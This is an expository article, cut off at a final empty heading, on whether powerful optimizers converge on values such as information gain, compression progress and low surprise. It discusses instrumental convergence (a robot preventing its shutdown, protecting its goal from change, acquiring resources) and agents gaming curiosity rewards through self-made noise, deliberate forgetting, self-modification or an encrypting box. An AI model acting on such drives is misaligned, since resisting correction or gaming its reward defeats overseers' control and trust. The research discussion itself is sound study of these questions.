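# Complexity, curiosity and free-energy minimization as values that advanced optimizers are said to converge on

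## The claim that powerful optimizers converge on certain values

Several writers have proposed that any sufficiently powerful goal-directed system ends up valuing the same kind of thing, whatever goal it started with. They suggest abstract values such as information, better compression of past experience, freedom from surprise, keeping options open, complexity and novelty. A final goal that many different starting points lead to is an attractor value, by analogy with the bottom of a bowl, where a marble settles wherever it is dropped. Much of the AI safety literature holds instead that a highly intelligent system could pursue almost any goal, even a pointless one, and might care about information only as a means to that goal.

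An optimizer is a system that chooses actions according to how well it expects them to serve a goal. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference lecture, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) defined intelligent systems in a similar way, whether they use neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms to choose. His recurring example is a robot that plays chess.

An agent values a final goal for its own sake and pursues an instrumental goal only because it helps achieve another goal. The essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* describes someone who wants chocolate and takes the car keys to drive to the supermarket. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate, they no longer have a reason to carry the keys. A goal is purely instrumental if the agent would drop it once it no longer helped achieve another goal.

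An agent also needs a world model, a representation of what exists and how it behaves, and its designers may well define its goal in terms of that model. This causes a problem under ontological refinement, the replacement of a world model by a more accurate one with different basic entities. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagined an agent that models the world with classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, understood as the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new model may not contain them at all. The agent then has a more accurate picture of the world but no obvious way to tell which states of it are good.

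### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the standard statement of the orthogonality thesis, which challenges the attractor claim. The thesis holds that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with nearly any final goal. An artificial mind might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or computing digits of pi.

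Bostrom's argument depends heavily on what he means by intelligence, which is skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way except when they will fall on a Tuesday. Even if this man is irrational, he could plan flawlessly and so count as highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense. Similarly, even if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully grasps them, an agent could plan superbly and lack the faculty for grasping them. Bostrom allows some weak constraints on which goals a mind can have. A very simple mind may have no room for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

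Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, distinguishes the bare possibility claim from a strong form, which holds that creating an intelligent agent with a given goal is no harder than computing the goal. If aliens offered a million dollars for every paperclip, people would have no special intellectual difficulty working out how to make a great many, so a paperclip maximizer needs only ordinary reasoning. An even stronger version claims that in practice intelligence and motivation have almost nothing to do with each other. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for defending the possibility claim and then relying on this one. The distinction matters here because the attractor claim conflicts with some of these versions but not others. The philosopher Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence*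 explicitly defends a narrower thesis, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist.

Bostrom paired orthogonality with the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that certain intermediate aims would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He credited the idea to Omohundro, whose *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) called such aims "drives", meaning tendencies that an advanced system will have unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Each drive follows from the system's final goal. A chess robot can't play chess if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent this. More computing power would help it play better, so it has a reason to acquire more. It also has a reason to protect its goal, because it would play less chess in the future if somebody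 changed that goal.

Bostrom calls this last tendency goal-content integrity. He considers it in a sense more fundamental than survival, since software that can copy itself may not care about keeping any particular body. But an agent might still change its final goal to make a believable promise to others, because it already wanted to become a certain kind of agent, or because storing a rarely used part of the goal takes more resources than that part is worth.

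Information is also useful to powerful optimizers. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a Self-Aware Systems article on Omohundro's own site, lists trading, spying, breaking in and better sensors as ways such systems would seek it. Bostrom is more guarded. In the standard model, information is worth the difference between the results an agent can expect from its best decisions with and without it. Suppose a prize is in one of two identical boxes and the agent may open one. Learning which box holds the prize raises the chance of winning from a half to one, so that information is worth half a prize. Learning who made the boxes is worth nothing because it changes no decision. Information also takes effort to collect and space to store, and an agent with a reliable adviser may prefer to have less of it. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable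 rock, attaches itself permanently, and digests part of its own brain.

The part of the claim about resources has formal support. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, modelled a universe divided into regions, with an agent whose utility is the sum of its utilities for each region. The agent is indifferent to what happens in some regions. They showed that if a plan in such a region uses only spare resources and returns everything it borrows, the agent can add the plan to its strategy without losing utility. Since extra resources can only widen its choices, the agent will tend to take them. However, its utility function is fixed throughout, so the theorem does not show how the agent could come to value the region or the resources for their own sake.

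Even if something is useful for many goals, agents may not pursue it. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits Bostrom's thesis into the claim that certain things would help achieve a wide range of goals and the claim that a wide range of agents will pursue them. He notes that money would help with many of his own goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Thorstad is responding to the argument that AI systems will seek power, but his point also applies to any quantity on the list, including information.

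### What the attractor claim can mean

Someone who calls a quantity an attractor may mean only that nearly every agent would find it useful. Benson-Tilsen and Soares report that Waser (2008) called ethics an attractor in the space of intelligent behaviour, arguing that cooperation and trade are themselves convergent instrumental goals. This is instrumental convergence under another name, and it is compatible with orthogonality because it assumes a wide range of final goals and concerns what would serve them. It is also a weak claim, since an agent that gathers information as a means will stop when the information stops helping.

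A bolder claim is that agents with many different starting goals come to want the quantity for its own sake. If this must happen to every sufficiently intelligent agent, then a superintelligent calculator of pi is impossible and orthogonality is false. If it happens only to most of them, such a calculator remains possible, but the idea that intelligence and motivation are nearly unrelated is weakened. The main obstacle to the claim, though, is goal-content integrity, an agent's tendency to protect its current goals. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book on the dangers of superintelligence, describes an AI that wants only to fill the universe with titanium cubes. The AI can foresee that it would be glad of a change to its goals once changed, but it would reject the change because the new version would make fewer cubes. The page concedes that training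 might mix some instrumental strategies into a language model's final goals, as evolution did with humans. Goal-content integrity cannot rule this out, because an agent protects only the goals it already has, and training is part of how those goals form.

Another argument is that as an agent refines its model of the world, goals about paperclips or temperatures become undefined, leaving only goals that can be stated in any model. A goal about surprise seems to qualify, because surprise can be calculated in any model that assigns probabilities to observations. If this is right, the orthogonality thesis fails for sufficiently advanced agents, because an agent could be a paperclip maximizer only until its understanding of physics became good enough.

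This argument has two gaps. It assumes that other goals can't be translated into a new ontology, but Bostrom remarks in a footnote that an agent might carry its old goal over, and de Blanc worked out a method for doing this in very small models. Also, a definition that survives a change of world model shows only that an agent could keep pursuing the quantity. It doesn't give an agent that never wanted low surprise a reason to start wanting it.

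The remaining version of the claim is about populations. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an online essay, argues that among agents that arise, persist, improve themselves and compete, natural selection favors goals that involve developing intelligence, keeping options open and expanding a model of the world. It grants that pure reason cannot compel a mind that starts from no assumptions, and that nothing in its argument guarantees compatibility with humans. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* argues more bluntly that an AI that wastes nothing on paperclips becomes better at existing than one that does, and displaces it. It compares giving an AI an initial goal to balancing a pencil on its point.

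Selection of this kind doesn't affect the possibility claim, but it does affect which agents will exist, and so whether to expect their goals to be arbitrary. The strength of this effect depends on how much a strange final goal handicaps an agent in competition, which may be rather little. A paperclip maximizer that plans well can see that it should outgrow its rivals before making paperclips. Until then it behaves much like an agent that wants growth for its own sake, and its handicap is the few resources it uses to store and protect its goal. Bostrom also considers a superintelligence with no serious rivals, which would no longer face this selection.

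### Entropy, surprise, information gain and compression

Most of the proposed values draw on information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. One bit is the answer to one fair yes-or-no question.

Surprise is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that an agent's model gave to what it then observed. If an agent knows that a coin lands heads nine times in ten, heads carries a surprise of about 0.15 bits and tails about 3.3. Entropy measures the uncertainty of the whole distribution and equals the average surprise the agent should expect before the toss. It is about 0.47 bits for this coin and exactly 1 bit for a fair coin.

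Information gain is how far an observation moves the agent's beliefs. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new beliefs from the old:

$$D(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{old}) = \sum_h \text{new}(h)\,\log_2 \frac{\text{new}(h)}{\text{old}(h)}$$

where *h* runs over the hypotheses. Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that a coin is fair or has two heads. It sees tails. The two-headed hypothesis is dead, belief in a fair coin goes from a half to one, and the gain is 1 bit. Had it seen heads, the two-headed hypothesis would have risen only to two thirds, for a gain of about 0.08 bits. Surprise and information gain can come apart completely: once the agent is certain that the coin is fair, every further toss still carries 1 bit of surprise and teaches it nothing.

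Kolmogorov complexity is defined without probabilities, as the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string on a chosen universal computer. A Python program of 18 characters, or 144 bits, prints a million zeros. A record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. Kolmogorov complexity has two drawbacks that matter later. No general procedure can compute it, and it is highest for pure noise, which few people would call complex in the sense they admire.

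### The six proposed values

The proponents come from different fields, and most had more modest aims than predicting the values of a superintelligence. The computer scientists Laurent Orseau and Jürgen Schmidhuber design agents that learn for the sake of learning. Karl Friston is a neuroscientist with a theory of how living things maintain themselves. The computer scientist Daniel Polani sought to measure how much control an organism has over what it will later sense. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley work on evolutionary algorithms. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson describes a trend in cosmic history without attributing a goal to anything.

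| Proposed value | Main proponent | Quantity maximized |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | Orseau | Expected divergence of the agent's later beliefs from its earlier ones |
| Compression progress | Schmidhuber | Bits saved in encoding past data when the agent's compressor improves |
| Low surprise | Friston | The negative of variational free energy, an upper bound on surprise |
| Open options | Polani | Empowerment: the most information that actions can carry to later sensor states |
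| Complexity | Chaisson | No agreed quantity; Chaisson uses the energy flowing through a system per second and per gram |
| Novelty | Lehman and Stanley | Average distance of a behaviour from the most similar behaviours seen so far |

These six quantities do not all favor the same behavior. An agent that only minimized surprise would have reason to stay where it can predict everything, while one that only maximized novelty would have reason to leave. Unless one quantity turns out to include the others, universal convergence on any one of them would be evidence against convergence on the other five.

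## Information gain, prediction error and the noisy television

Of the six proposed values, information gain is the closest to what people usually mean by curiosity. Researchers have also built "curious" agents that maximize prediction error or the entropy of their observations. All three tend to be high when an agent meets something new that it can learn, but they diverge when it meets something that will stay unpredictable.

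Prediction error is the gap between what the agent's model predicted and what the agent observed. If the model assigns probabilities, surprise is the natural measure of this gap. Many experiments instead use the squared distance between the predicted and actual observations, which is equivalent to surprise, apart from constants, if the model assumes bell-curve errors of fixed width. Before it acts, the agent can calculate the average surprise, called entropy, and the average information gain, called expected information gain.

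An agent that knows a coin is fair gets 1 bit of surprise from each toss and learns nothing. Suppose instead that the coin lands heads either one time in four or three times in four, and the agent thinks the two equally likely. It gives heads a probability of one half, so the first toss again has an entropy of 1 bit. Heads raises its belief in the heads-heavy version from a half to three quarters, tails lowers it to a quarter, and either way the agent gains about 0.19 bits of information about which version it has. It expects to gain about 0.14 bits from the second toss and less from later ones. The expected total never exceeds 1 bit, the agent's initial uncertainty about the version. Even once it knows the version, each toss still carries about 0.81 bits of surprise on average.

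If the agent can toss only one of these coins, ten times, and wants the most entropy, it will pick the fair coin, which gives 10 bits compared with at most about 9.1 for the other, and it will learn nothing from the tosses. An agent that wants information will pick the other coin.

The general relation is

$$H(\xi) = \sum_\nu w_\nu H(\nu) + \sum_\nu w_\nu D(\nu\,\|\,\xi)$$

where *ν* runs over the agent's hypotheses about its environment, *w* is the probability it gives to each, and *ξ* is its overall prediction, the average of the hypotheses weighted by *w*. The left side is the entropy of the next observation. The first sum is the noise that would remain if the agent knew which hypothesis was true, and the second is the expected information gain. For the second coin, 1 bit splits into 0.81 bits of noise and 0.19 bits of information.

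### Knowledge-seeking agents

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards that somebody else has defined. The theoretical limit of this approach is AIXI, an agent proposed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) objected that AIXI is not fully autonomous because it needs a teacher to supply the rewards. He replaced the reward with the goal of exploring the world completely.

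The agent seeks observations to which its own model gave a low probability. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a thesis that implements these agents in software, describes two versions. One scores an observation by the negative of its probability and the other by its surprise. The difference matters for rare events, because surprise grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, while the negative probability never rises above zero.

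An agent can seek knowledge by seeking improbable observations if the environment is deterministic. Each hypothesis then predicts exactly one outcome, so the first sum in the equation is zero. The agent can be unsure what will happen only because it doesn't know which hypothesis is true, and whatever it sees will rule some of them out. Orseau proved that the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of horizon functions, which are rules for how far ahead it plans. Its results eventually become as good as those of an agent that knew the environment from the start. AIXI has no such guarantee, because it can decide that its current behavior is good enough and stop exploring. Orseau's theorem measures optimality by the goal he gave the agent, so it doesn't cover agents that start with other goals.

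In a random environment, an agent that seeks improbable observations cannot tell noise from its own ignorance. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013), Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter therefore defined an agent that maximizes only expected information gain. Their definition covers any countable set of random environments and any prior, or initial distribution of belief, over them. They proved that the agent does not count noise as information and that it learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, which an ordinary Bayesian agent may not learn. The agent avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps, although other work is much more pessimistic about where thorough exploration leads.

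Nobody can run either agent over the class of all computable environments, but Aslanides ran small versions in his program AIXIjs. He put them in a gridworld, a maze of square tiles, where one tile near a corner produces random observations. The two agents that seek improbable observations got "hooked on noise" and did not explore, while the agent that seeks information gain explored normally. A random tile, or an ordinary television tuned to no channel, would cause this failure if it had so many possible outputs, each improbable, that watching it scored higher than anything the agent could discover elsewhere.

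### How much there is to learn

The limit on the second coin holds generally. If an agent's prior has finite entropy, the total information it can expect to gain in its lifetime is no greater than that entropy. In one of Aslanides's experiments, the agent knows the layout of a 10×10 maze but not which tile dispenses a reward. The dispenser can be in at most 100 places, so there are at most about 6.6 bits to learn. Once the agent finds the dispenser, it can reject every other hypothesis and has nothing left to learn.

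The supply of information lasts longer if the agent starts with more open questions. Suppose it has a continuous prior that treats every possible bias of a coin, from always tails to always heads, as equally likely. There is no limit to what it can learn, since it can always determine the bias to another decimal place. But it expects to gain about 4.4 bits from a thousand tosses and only about 9.4 from a million. Each further bit requires roughly quadrupling the total number of tosses. Aslanides saw the same pattern when he gave his agent a less informed model of the maze. By its two-hundredth step, the agent had long since visited every reachable tile but still had a little left to learn about each.

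Solomonoff's universal prior, which AIXI uses, gives each computable environment a weight of about 2<sup>−K</sup>, where K is its Kolmogorov complexity. The entropy of this prior is infinite because, up to a constant factor, it gives every possibility at least as much weight as any computable prior does, and some computable priors are spread so thinly that their entropy is infinite. One common definition of information gain, the fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs, fails here because infinity minus infinity is undefined. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's new and old beliefs still works. The gain expected from any one observation is finite, since it can't exceed the entropy of the observation, but the total over an unlimited future is infinite. An agent that gave all future gains full weight could not rank its plans, so it has to discount the future or plan only a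 limited way ahead.

Even so, the information an agent can gain in any particular computable world is limited. If the shortest description of the true environment is 10,000 bits long, the prior gives it a weight of about 2<sup>−10,000</sup>, and an agent whose beliefs settle on it gains about 10,000 bits in total. The infinite total comes only from averaging over ever more complex worlds. Aslanides points out that beliefs over so broad a class never settle completely, because some hypotheses always remain unrefuted. One example is the hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. The agent therefore always has some doubts to investigate, but investigating them yields less and less information.

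How soon an agent runs out of information to gain also depends on what its hypotheses are about. Orseau's hypotheses describe how the environment behaves. An agent that instead valued information about the current state of things could repeatedly shake a die in a closed box and look inside, gaining about 2.6 bits each time for as long as the box lasted. Both results are unattractive if information gain is supposed to be the goal on which advanced agents converge. An agent that wants to know the laws of its world will eventually find all its remaining actions almost equally pointless, and one that wants to know the state of its world can keep meeting its goal by shaking a die.

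An agent that wants information only as a means to other goals has neither problem, since it stops investigating when the information no longer helps. BayesExp, an agent that Aslanides attributes to Tor Lattimore, follows a similar rule. It pursues reward and explores, in bursts, only when the expected information gain exceeds a threshold that falls over time.

### The noisy television in experiments

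Exact Bayesian updating over many hypotheses takes too much computation for agents that see through a camera or play video games, so most experiments on curiosity reward a substitute that is easier to compute, often prediction error. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 simulated environments with prediction error as their only reward. The agents did surprisingly well. One version outscored an agent acting at random in 75% of the 48 Atari games, and another agent passed several levels of Super Mario Bros. Agents learned to avoid dying, because death returned them to the start of the game, which they could already predict. When a curious agent played both sides of Pong, the rallies became so long that they broke the emulator.

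Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity matches the score so often because game designers build games to keep showing players something new. They also warn that in a random environment, the expected reward for prediction error equals the entropy of what happens next, even if the agent's model is perfect. They had not seen this cause trouble in the games, so they tested it in a maze of nine rooms, where the only external reward was for reaching the last room. Agents without curiosity never reached it, while agents with curiosity usually learned to reach it every time. When the researchers added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel, learning slowed drastically, although some agents reached the goal reliably after much longer training.

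In one version of the experiment, the agent measured its prediction errors only on features of the image that help a network work out which action the agent took. This should filter out distractions the agent doesn't affect, such as leaves blowing in the wind, but it doesn't filter out a television that the agent controls, because the agent's actions change the picture.

Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, trained a model to predict both the next observation and how much error noise would cause, then subtracted the predicted noise from the prediction-error reward. They first tested this on pairs of handwritten digits, in which a 0 was always followed by the identical image and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. Plain prediction error kept giving the random pairs a much larger reward, while the corrected reward became equal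 for both. They then tested agents in mazes of four and six rooms containing a television that the agent could trigger. Agents with either reward explored well without the television, but only those with the corrected reward explored much with it.

Another approach is to reward improvement in the model. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, call their version Learning Progress Monitoring. A second network estimates how large the model's error on an observation would have been before the model's last update, and the reward is that estimate minus the current error. Static gives no lasting reward because the model never gets better at predicting it. The reward fell to zero for both kinds of digit pair after about 150 training steps. The method of Mavor-Parker and colleagues took about 400 steps and favored the random pairs for part of that time.

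Hou and colleagues also tested agents that saw color images in a three-room maze with 2,176 possible positions. In one condition, a wall displayed random pixels. In another, the agent saw a random photograph whenever it stood idle. Learning Progress Monitoring visited the most positions in both, about 1,434 and 1,340. Without noise, a rival method that rewards distance from earlier observations did slightly better. The advantage of Learning Progress Monitoring was less clear in a task in which the agent drives a car up a hill. Without noise, it covered 77% of the possible states, against 91% for an agent rewarded for disagreement among several models. With noise that the agent could trigger, it covered 67%, against 61% for the other agent, but results varied so much between runs that this difference may be due to chance.

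Hou and colleagues describe their reward as a "monotone indicator" of information gain. However, assuming a simple form of noise, they prove only that the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain and that one is zero exactly when the other is. A large reward could therefore still accompany a small gain.

In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) test an agent on a 30×30 grid where half the cells are noisy. Each of the 450 cells on the left always shows the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while each cell on the right shows a new random pattern at every visit. The agent starts on the noisy side of the border and takes 35,000 steps. Bhaskara and Wang then measure its model's prediction error on the left half, averaged over five runs.

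An agent rewarded for raw prediction error moved into the noisy half within a few thousand steps and stayed there. Its final error was 7.11, against 2.35 for an agent that moved at random. Rewarding the improvement from a single training step gave a final error of 2.94, still worse than random movement, because the change in error on one observation is a very noisy measurement. Bhaskara and Wang's method trains a critic network to estimate the error that will remain on each cell after training, and rewards only the error above that estimate. The agent using this method had a final error of 1.86, close to the 1.74 of an agent that was told the true noise level. In the last 5,000 steps it spent 71% of its time in the half where it could learn something, against 43% for random movement.

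| Reward | Noise tied to a place | Noise the agent can trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Agent stays in the noise (Bhaskara and Wang) | Much slower to reach the goal (Burda and colleagues) |
| Prediction error on features the agent affects | – | Coverage in the car task falls from 91% to 13% (Hou and colleagues) |
| Prediction error minus predicted noise | – | Explores mazes where plain error fails (Mavor-Parker and colleagues); coverage in the car task falls from 33% to 13% (Hou and colleagues) |
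| Learning progress against an estimated earlier error | Best in the three-room maze (Hou and colleagues) | Best in the three-room maze; coverage in the car task falls from 77% to 67% (Hou and colleagues) |
| Prediction error minus a learned noise floor | Best in the half-random grid (Bhaskara and Wang) | Not tested |

These comparisons come mostly from researchers testing their own methods, and the second and third rows show how much the setting matters. Learning progress has the broadest support because it held up under both kinds of noise and in several environments. The critic has so far worked in one small grid where the agent has no television to switch on. In all these experiments the designers wrote the curiosity reward, so the results show how an agent with such a goal behaves, but they are not evidence that agents acquire it.

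### How an agent can game its own curiosity reward

The channel-changing agent found a way to produce its own reward. Burda and colleagues observe that an agent that is itself the source of randomness can reward itself without making any progress. It can do this without a television, for example by shuffling cards or spinning in place until its view blurs. A reward that subtracts noise prevents this as long as the agent recognizes the noise as noise.

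Burda and colleagues note that a weak learning algorithm, or a model too simple for its environment, traps an agent in the same way as real randomness. An agent rewarded for prediction error would therefore have a reason to keep its model poor if it could. If it switched off its own learning, it could keep being surprised by a perfectly regular world. Mavor-Parker and colleagues use separate networks to make predictions and choose actions. This gives the agent less control over its model, but it still chooses the experiences from which the model learns.

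Rewarding improvement removes the reason to stop learning, since a model that never improves earns nothing. But it creates a reason to forget. If the agent learns a fact, loses it and learns it again, its model has improved twice. Bhaskara and Wang point out that simple curiosity rewards ignore what happens to earlier knowledge, so a model may get worse at things it had already learned while the agent explores elsewhere. They propose to reward the change in the model's error over everything the agent has visited so far. Without discounting, the total reward for a run of *T* steps works out as

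$$C = \sum_{t=0}^{T} (b_t - f_t)$$

where *b*<sub>t</sub> is the error that the model made on what the agent met at step *t*, and *f*<sub>t</sub> is the error that the model makes on the same thing at the end of training. The formula does not remove the incentive to forget. Suppose the model's error on some cell is 1 at the first visit and training reduces it to 0. A second visit adds nothing. If the model forgets the cell in between, its error at the second visit is 1 again, and once it has relearned the cell the total is 2. None of these experiments shows an agent forgetting on purpose, and the agents had no direct means of doing so. A more capable agent that could edit its own memory would.

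The critic brings a different trade-off. Bhaskara and Wang acknowledge that a model of limited size may never learn some regular patterns, and that their critic then treats the remaining error as noise. This keeps the agent from getting stuck on patterns it will never learn, but it also makes the agent lose interest in anything that would require a better model. An agent with a poor model will therefore act sooner as if there were nothing left to learn.

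An ideal Bayesian agent that seeks information gain avoids all of this by definition, because it never forgets and has a fixed set of hypotheses. It would also have little reason to tamper with its own senses. Aslanides gave a reward-seeking agent a tile that let it modify itself so that every observation carried the maximum reward. The agent went straight to the tile once it could plan far enough ahead to reach it. An information-seeking agent would soon gain nothing from such a constant signal, because it could predict it perfectly.

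For an agent that can edit its own memory, though, it matters whether the goal is to know things or to learn them. The two goals lead to much the same behavior as long as the agent never forgets. But an agent that values knowing would protect its memories, while one that values learning could erase them and learn the same things again, which would let it keep learning after it ran out of new things to learn.

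## Compression progress

Jürgen Schmidhuber has in mind roughly an agent that values learning more than knowing. In 1990 he described a curious agent that sought out large prediction errors. He then saw that such an agent would get stuck on noise, and from 1991 he rewarded improvement in the agent's predictions instead. His mature theory measures this improvement in bits, rewarding the agent whenever it finds a shorter way to encode everything it has seen.

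### How the agent earns its reward

*Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) describes an agent that stores its entire history of actions and observations. A compressor, such as a neural network that predicts some of the data from the rest, searches this history for regularities that would let the agent encode it in fewer bits. Whenever the compressor improves, the agent receives a reward proportional to the number of bits saved. A controller, trained by reinforcement learning, chooses actions to maximize expected reward.

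In symbols, the reward is

$$r_{t+1} = C(p_t, h_{t+1}) - C(p_{t+1}, h_{t+1})$$

where *h*<sub>t+1</sub> is the history up to time *t*+1, and *p*<sub>t</sub> and *p*<sub>t+1</sub> are the compressor before and after the latest round of learning. *C* is the number of bits it takes to write down the compressor together with whatever it fails to predict. Both compressors work on the same history, so the agent earns nothing just by receiving more data. It can't profit by copying the history into its compressor either, because *C* includes the compressor's own length.

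Suppose an agent has recorded 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, using one bit per toss. Once its compressor learns the bias, the record shrinks to about 470 bits, plus a few to state the bias. The agent's reward is the number of bits saved, a little over 500, and later tosses add nothing to it. The agent also soon gets bored with a dark room or a television showing static.

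Whether data looks like noise to an agent depends on its compressor. The digits of π look random to simple statistical predictors, but a short program can generate them. An agent that only counts frequencies would find the digits uninteresting, while one that can search through programs might eventually replace millions of stored digits with a few lines of code.

### Science, art and jokes

Schmidhuber calls an observation beautiful to a particular observer if the observer can encode it in few bits, and interesting for as long as that number is falling. He applies this to science, music and art. Newton's law of gravity is a short formula that lets us encode observations of falling apples in fewer bits, and Einstein's theory reduced the number further by explaining many cases in which Newton's predictions were off. A listener tires of a song after hearing it ten times in a row because there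 is nothing left to learn in it, but also dislikes music so unfamiliar that no pattern emerges. In his view, scientists and artists both seek compression progress, though scientists write down the regularities they find, while somebody looking at a painting may only sense them.

Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, applies the theory to a joke about the "Four Big F's" that drive living things: feeding, fighting, fleeing and mating. The last word breaks the pattern, so the listener needs extra bits to store it. The listener then connects it with what they already know about the fourth F, which saves bits. In the theory, the fun is the number of bits saved.

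The evidence for all this is thin. Schmidhuber cites a 2005 finding by Baldi and Itti that a form of information gain predicted some patterns of human visual attention better than certain earlier models. Otherwise he relies mostly on examples like those above. He also excludes pleasures that come from elsewhere, such as enjoying a song because it brings back a first kiss. This makes the theory hard to refute, since if someone still enjoys a song after a hundred hearings, a defender can attribute the enjoyment to happy memories. He does propose a fair test, in which people learn to anticipate patterned sequences and researchers check whether their enjoyment peaks when their predictions are improving fastest.

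It is less clear whether he means compression progress to be a final goal. Schmidhuber (2007), in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention*, postulates that intelligent agents "function or should function" this way, which could be a prediction or advice. A year later he argued that every intelligent system with goals should want to compress its observations, because a short explanation of the past usually helps to predict the future. This is an instance of instrumental convergence. He adds that a universal learning algorithm with enough computing power would discover curiosity wherever it helped, but that designers should build the drive in because real agents have limited computing power and may rarely receive any other reward. The argument gives no reason to expect an agent without the drive to adopt it for its own sake.

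### The encrypting box

Schmidhuber presented the theory on October 3, 2009, at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. The New Atlantis (2009) described his examples of a robot bored by a dark room and an artist who could capture Barack Obama's face in five lines. The magazine's blogger objected that much creativity is the opposite of stripping things down, arguing that people admire a Jackson Pollock painting rather than the simple fractal equations that may lie behind it.

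According to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk who was in the audience, Schmidhuber also proposed the gain in compression of sensory data as the best and most moral goal for an AI, because it would lead the AI to do science and make art. The live report does not mention this proposal, so the evidence for it is Yudkowsky's recollection. In the question session, Yudkowsky granted that science compresses observations but said the AI could gain far more compression by building a device that encrypts a very regular stream of data with a secret random key, shows the AI the result, and then reveals the key.

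Suppose the device encrypts a billion zeros with a 256-bit key. Without the key, nobody can tell the output of a good cipher from a billion coin tosses, so the AI has to store all billion bits. Once the device displays the key, the AI can replace the billion bits with the key and a short instruction to encrypt a billion zeros with it. This takes a few hundred bits if the AI already has a program for the cipher, so the reward is almost a billion bits.

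Schmidhuber estimates that a human brain could store a lifetime of sensory input at about 100,000 bits per second. At that rate, a reward of a billion bits equals what the AI would get for finding a way to reconstruct nearly three hours of experience from a line of text. An ordinary computer can encrypt a billion bits in about a second, then start again with a new key.

An agent rewarded for compression progress can collect reward from a box that outputs seemingly random data and then reveals the key that makes it compressible. The agent isn't tampering with its reward signal, since the key does give it a shorter description of its history. It has also learned something true, but the key applies only to that data, while Newton's law of gravitation also applies to apples that haven't fallen yet.

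The box is also close to the best the agent can do, because an agent can't save more bits than it has taken in, and the box lets it save nearly all of them. Science and art could save at most slightly more from the same amount of data. Schmidhuber expects the curiosity reward to become negligible in a world where there is nothing new left to learn, so that outside rewards such as food take over, but an agent with a box would never reach that point.

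### Why only a limited compressor profits

The encrypted string's Kolmogorov complexity is low even before the key appears, because a short program can produce the string without being given the key. The program contains the first few hundred bits of the string, tries every key until one reproduces them, and then prints the rest. An agent that always found the shortest program would already have compressed the string, and the key would not help it compress the string further. But there are 2<sup>256</sup> possible keys, or about 10<sup>77</sup>, far more than any physical computer could try.

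*Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) analyzes a similar example, credited to Steve Rayhawk. A generator stretches a random seed of *n* bits into 2<sup>n</sup> bits that look random, and the agent later obtains the seed. If descriptions are measured only by length, having the seed saves nothing, because a program can search for it. Looks also considers a measure that adds the logarithm of the running time, so that halving the time is worth one bit. The seed then saves at most about log *n* bits, which is 5 bits for a 30-bit seed and a string of about a billion bits.

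The billion encrypted zeros give a similarly small reward. Searching for the key takes about 2<sup>264</sup> steps, which add 264 bits, while printing the string with a known key takes about 2<sup>30</sup> steps, which add 30. The two programs are about equally long, so the key saves roughly 230 bits instead of a billion. However, the rewards are this small only for an agent that can find the best program by its own measure. Looks points out that Schmidhuber designed the principle for agents with too little computing power to search through the seeds, and they would collect the full reward.

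Schmidhuber notes that an agent can make compression progress in two ways, by finding new regularities in data it already has or by gathering new data and learning to compress them. A perfect compressor has already found every regularity in its data, so it could make progress only by learning about the world from new observations. This should run low as the agent comes closer to understanding everything, much as information gain does. That is a problem for the idea that ever more powerful optimizers converge on compression progress, because they would have less of it left to pursue.

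No real optimizer will be a perfect compressor, though, and the box works on any imperfect one. Each bit added to the key doubles the search for it but adds little to the work of encryption, so even a very powerful agent could build a box it could not crack. Greater engineering skill would only help it build the box sooner. An agent that cared only about compression progress would also have a reason to leave ciphers unbroken, since it would make no further progress from a cipher it had broken.

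### Looks's two caveats

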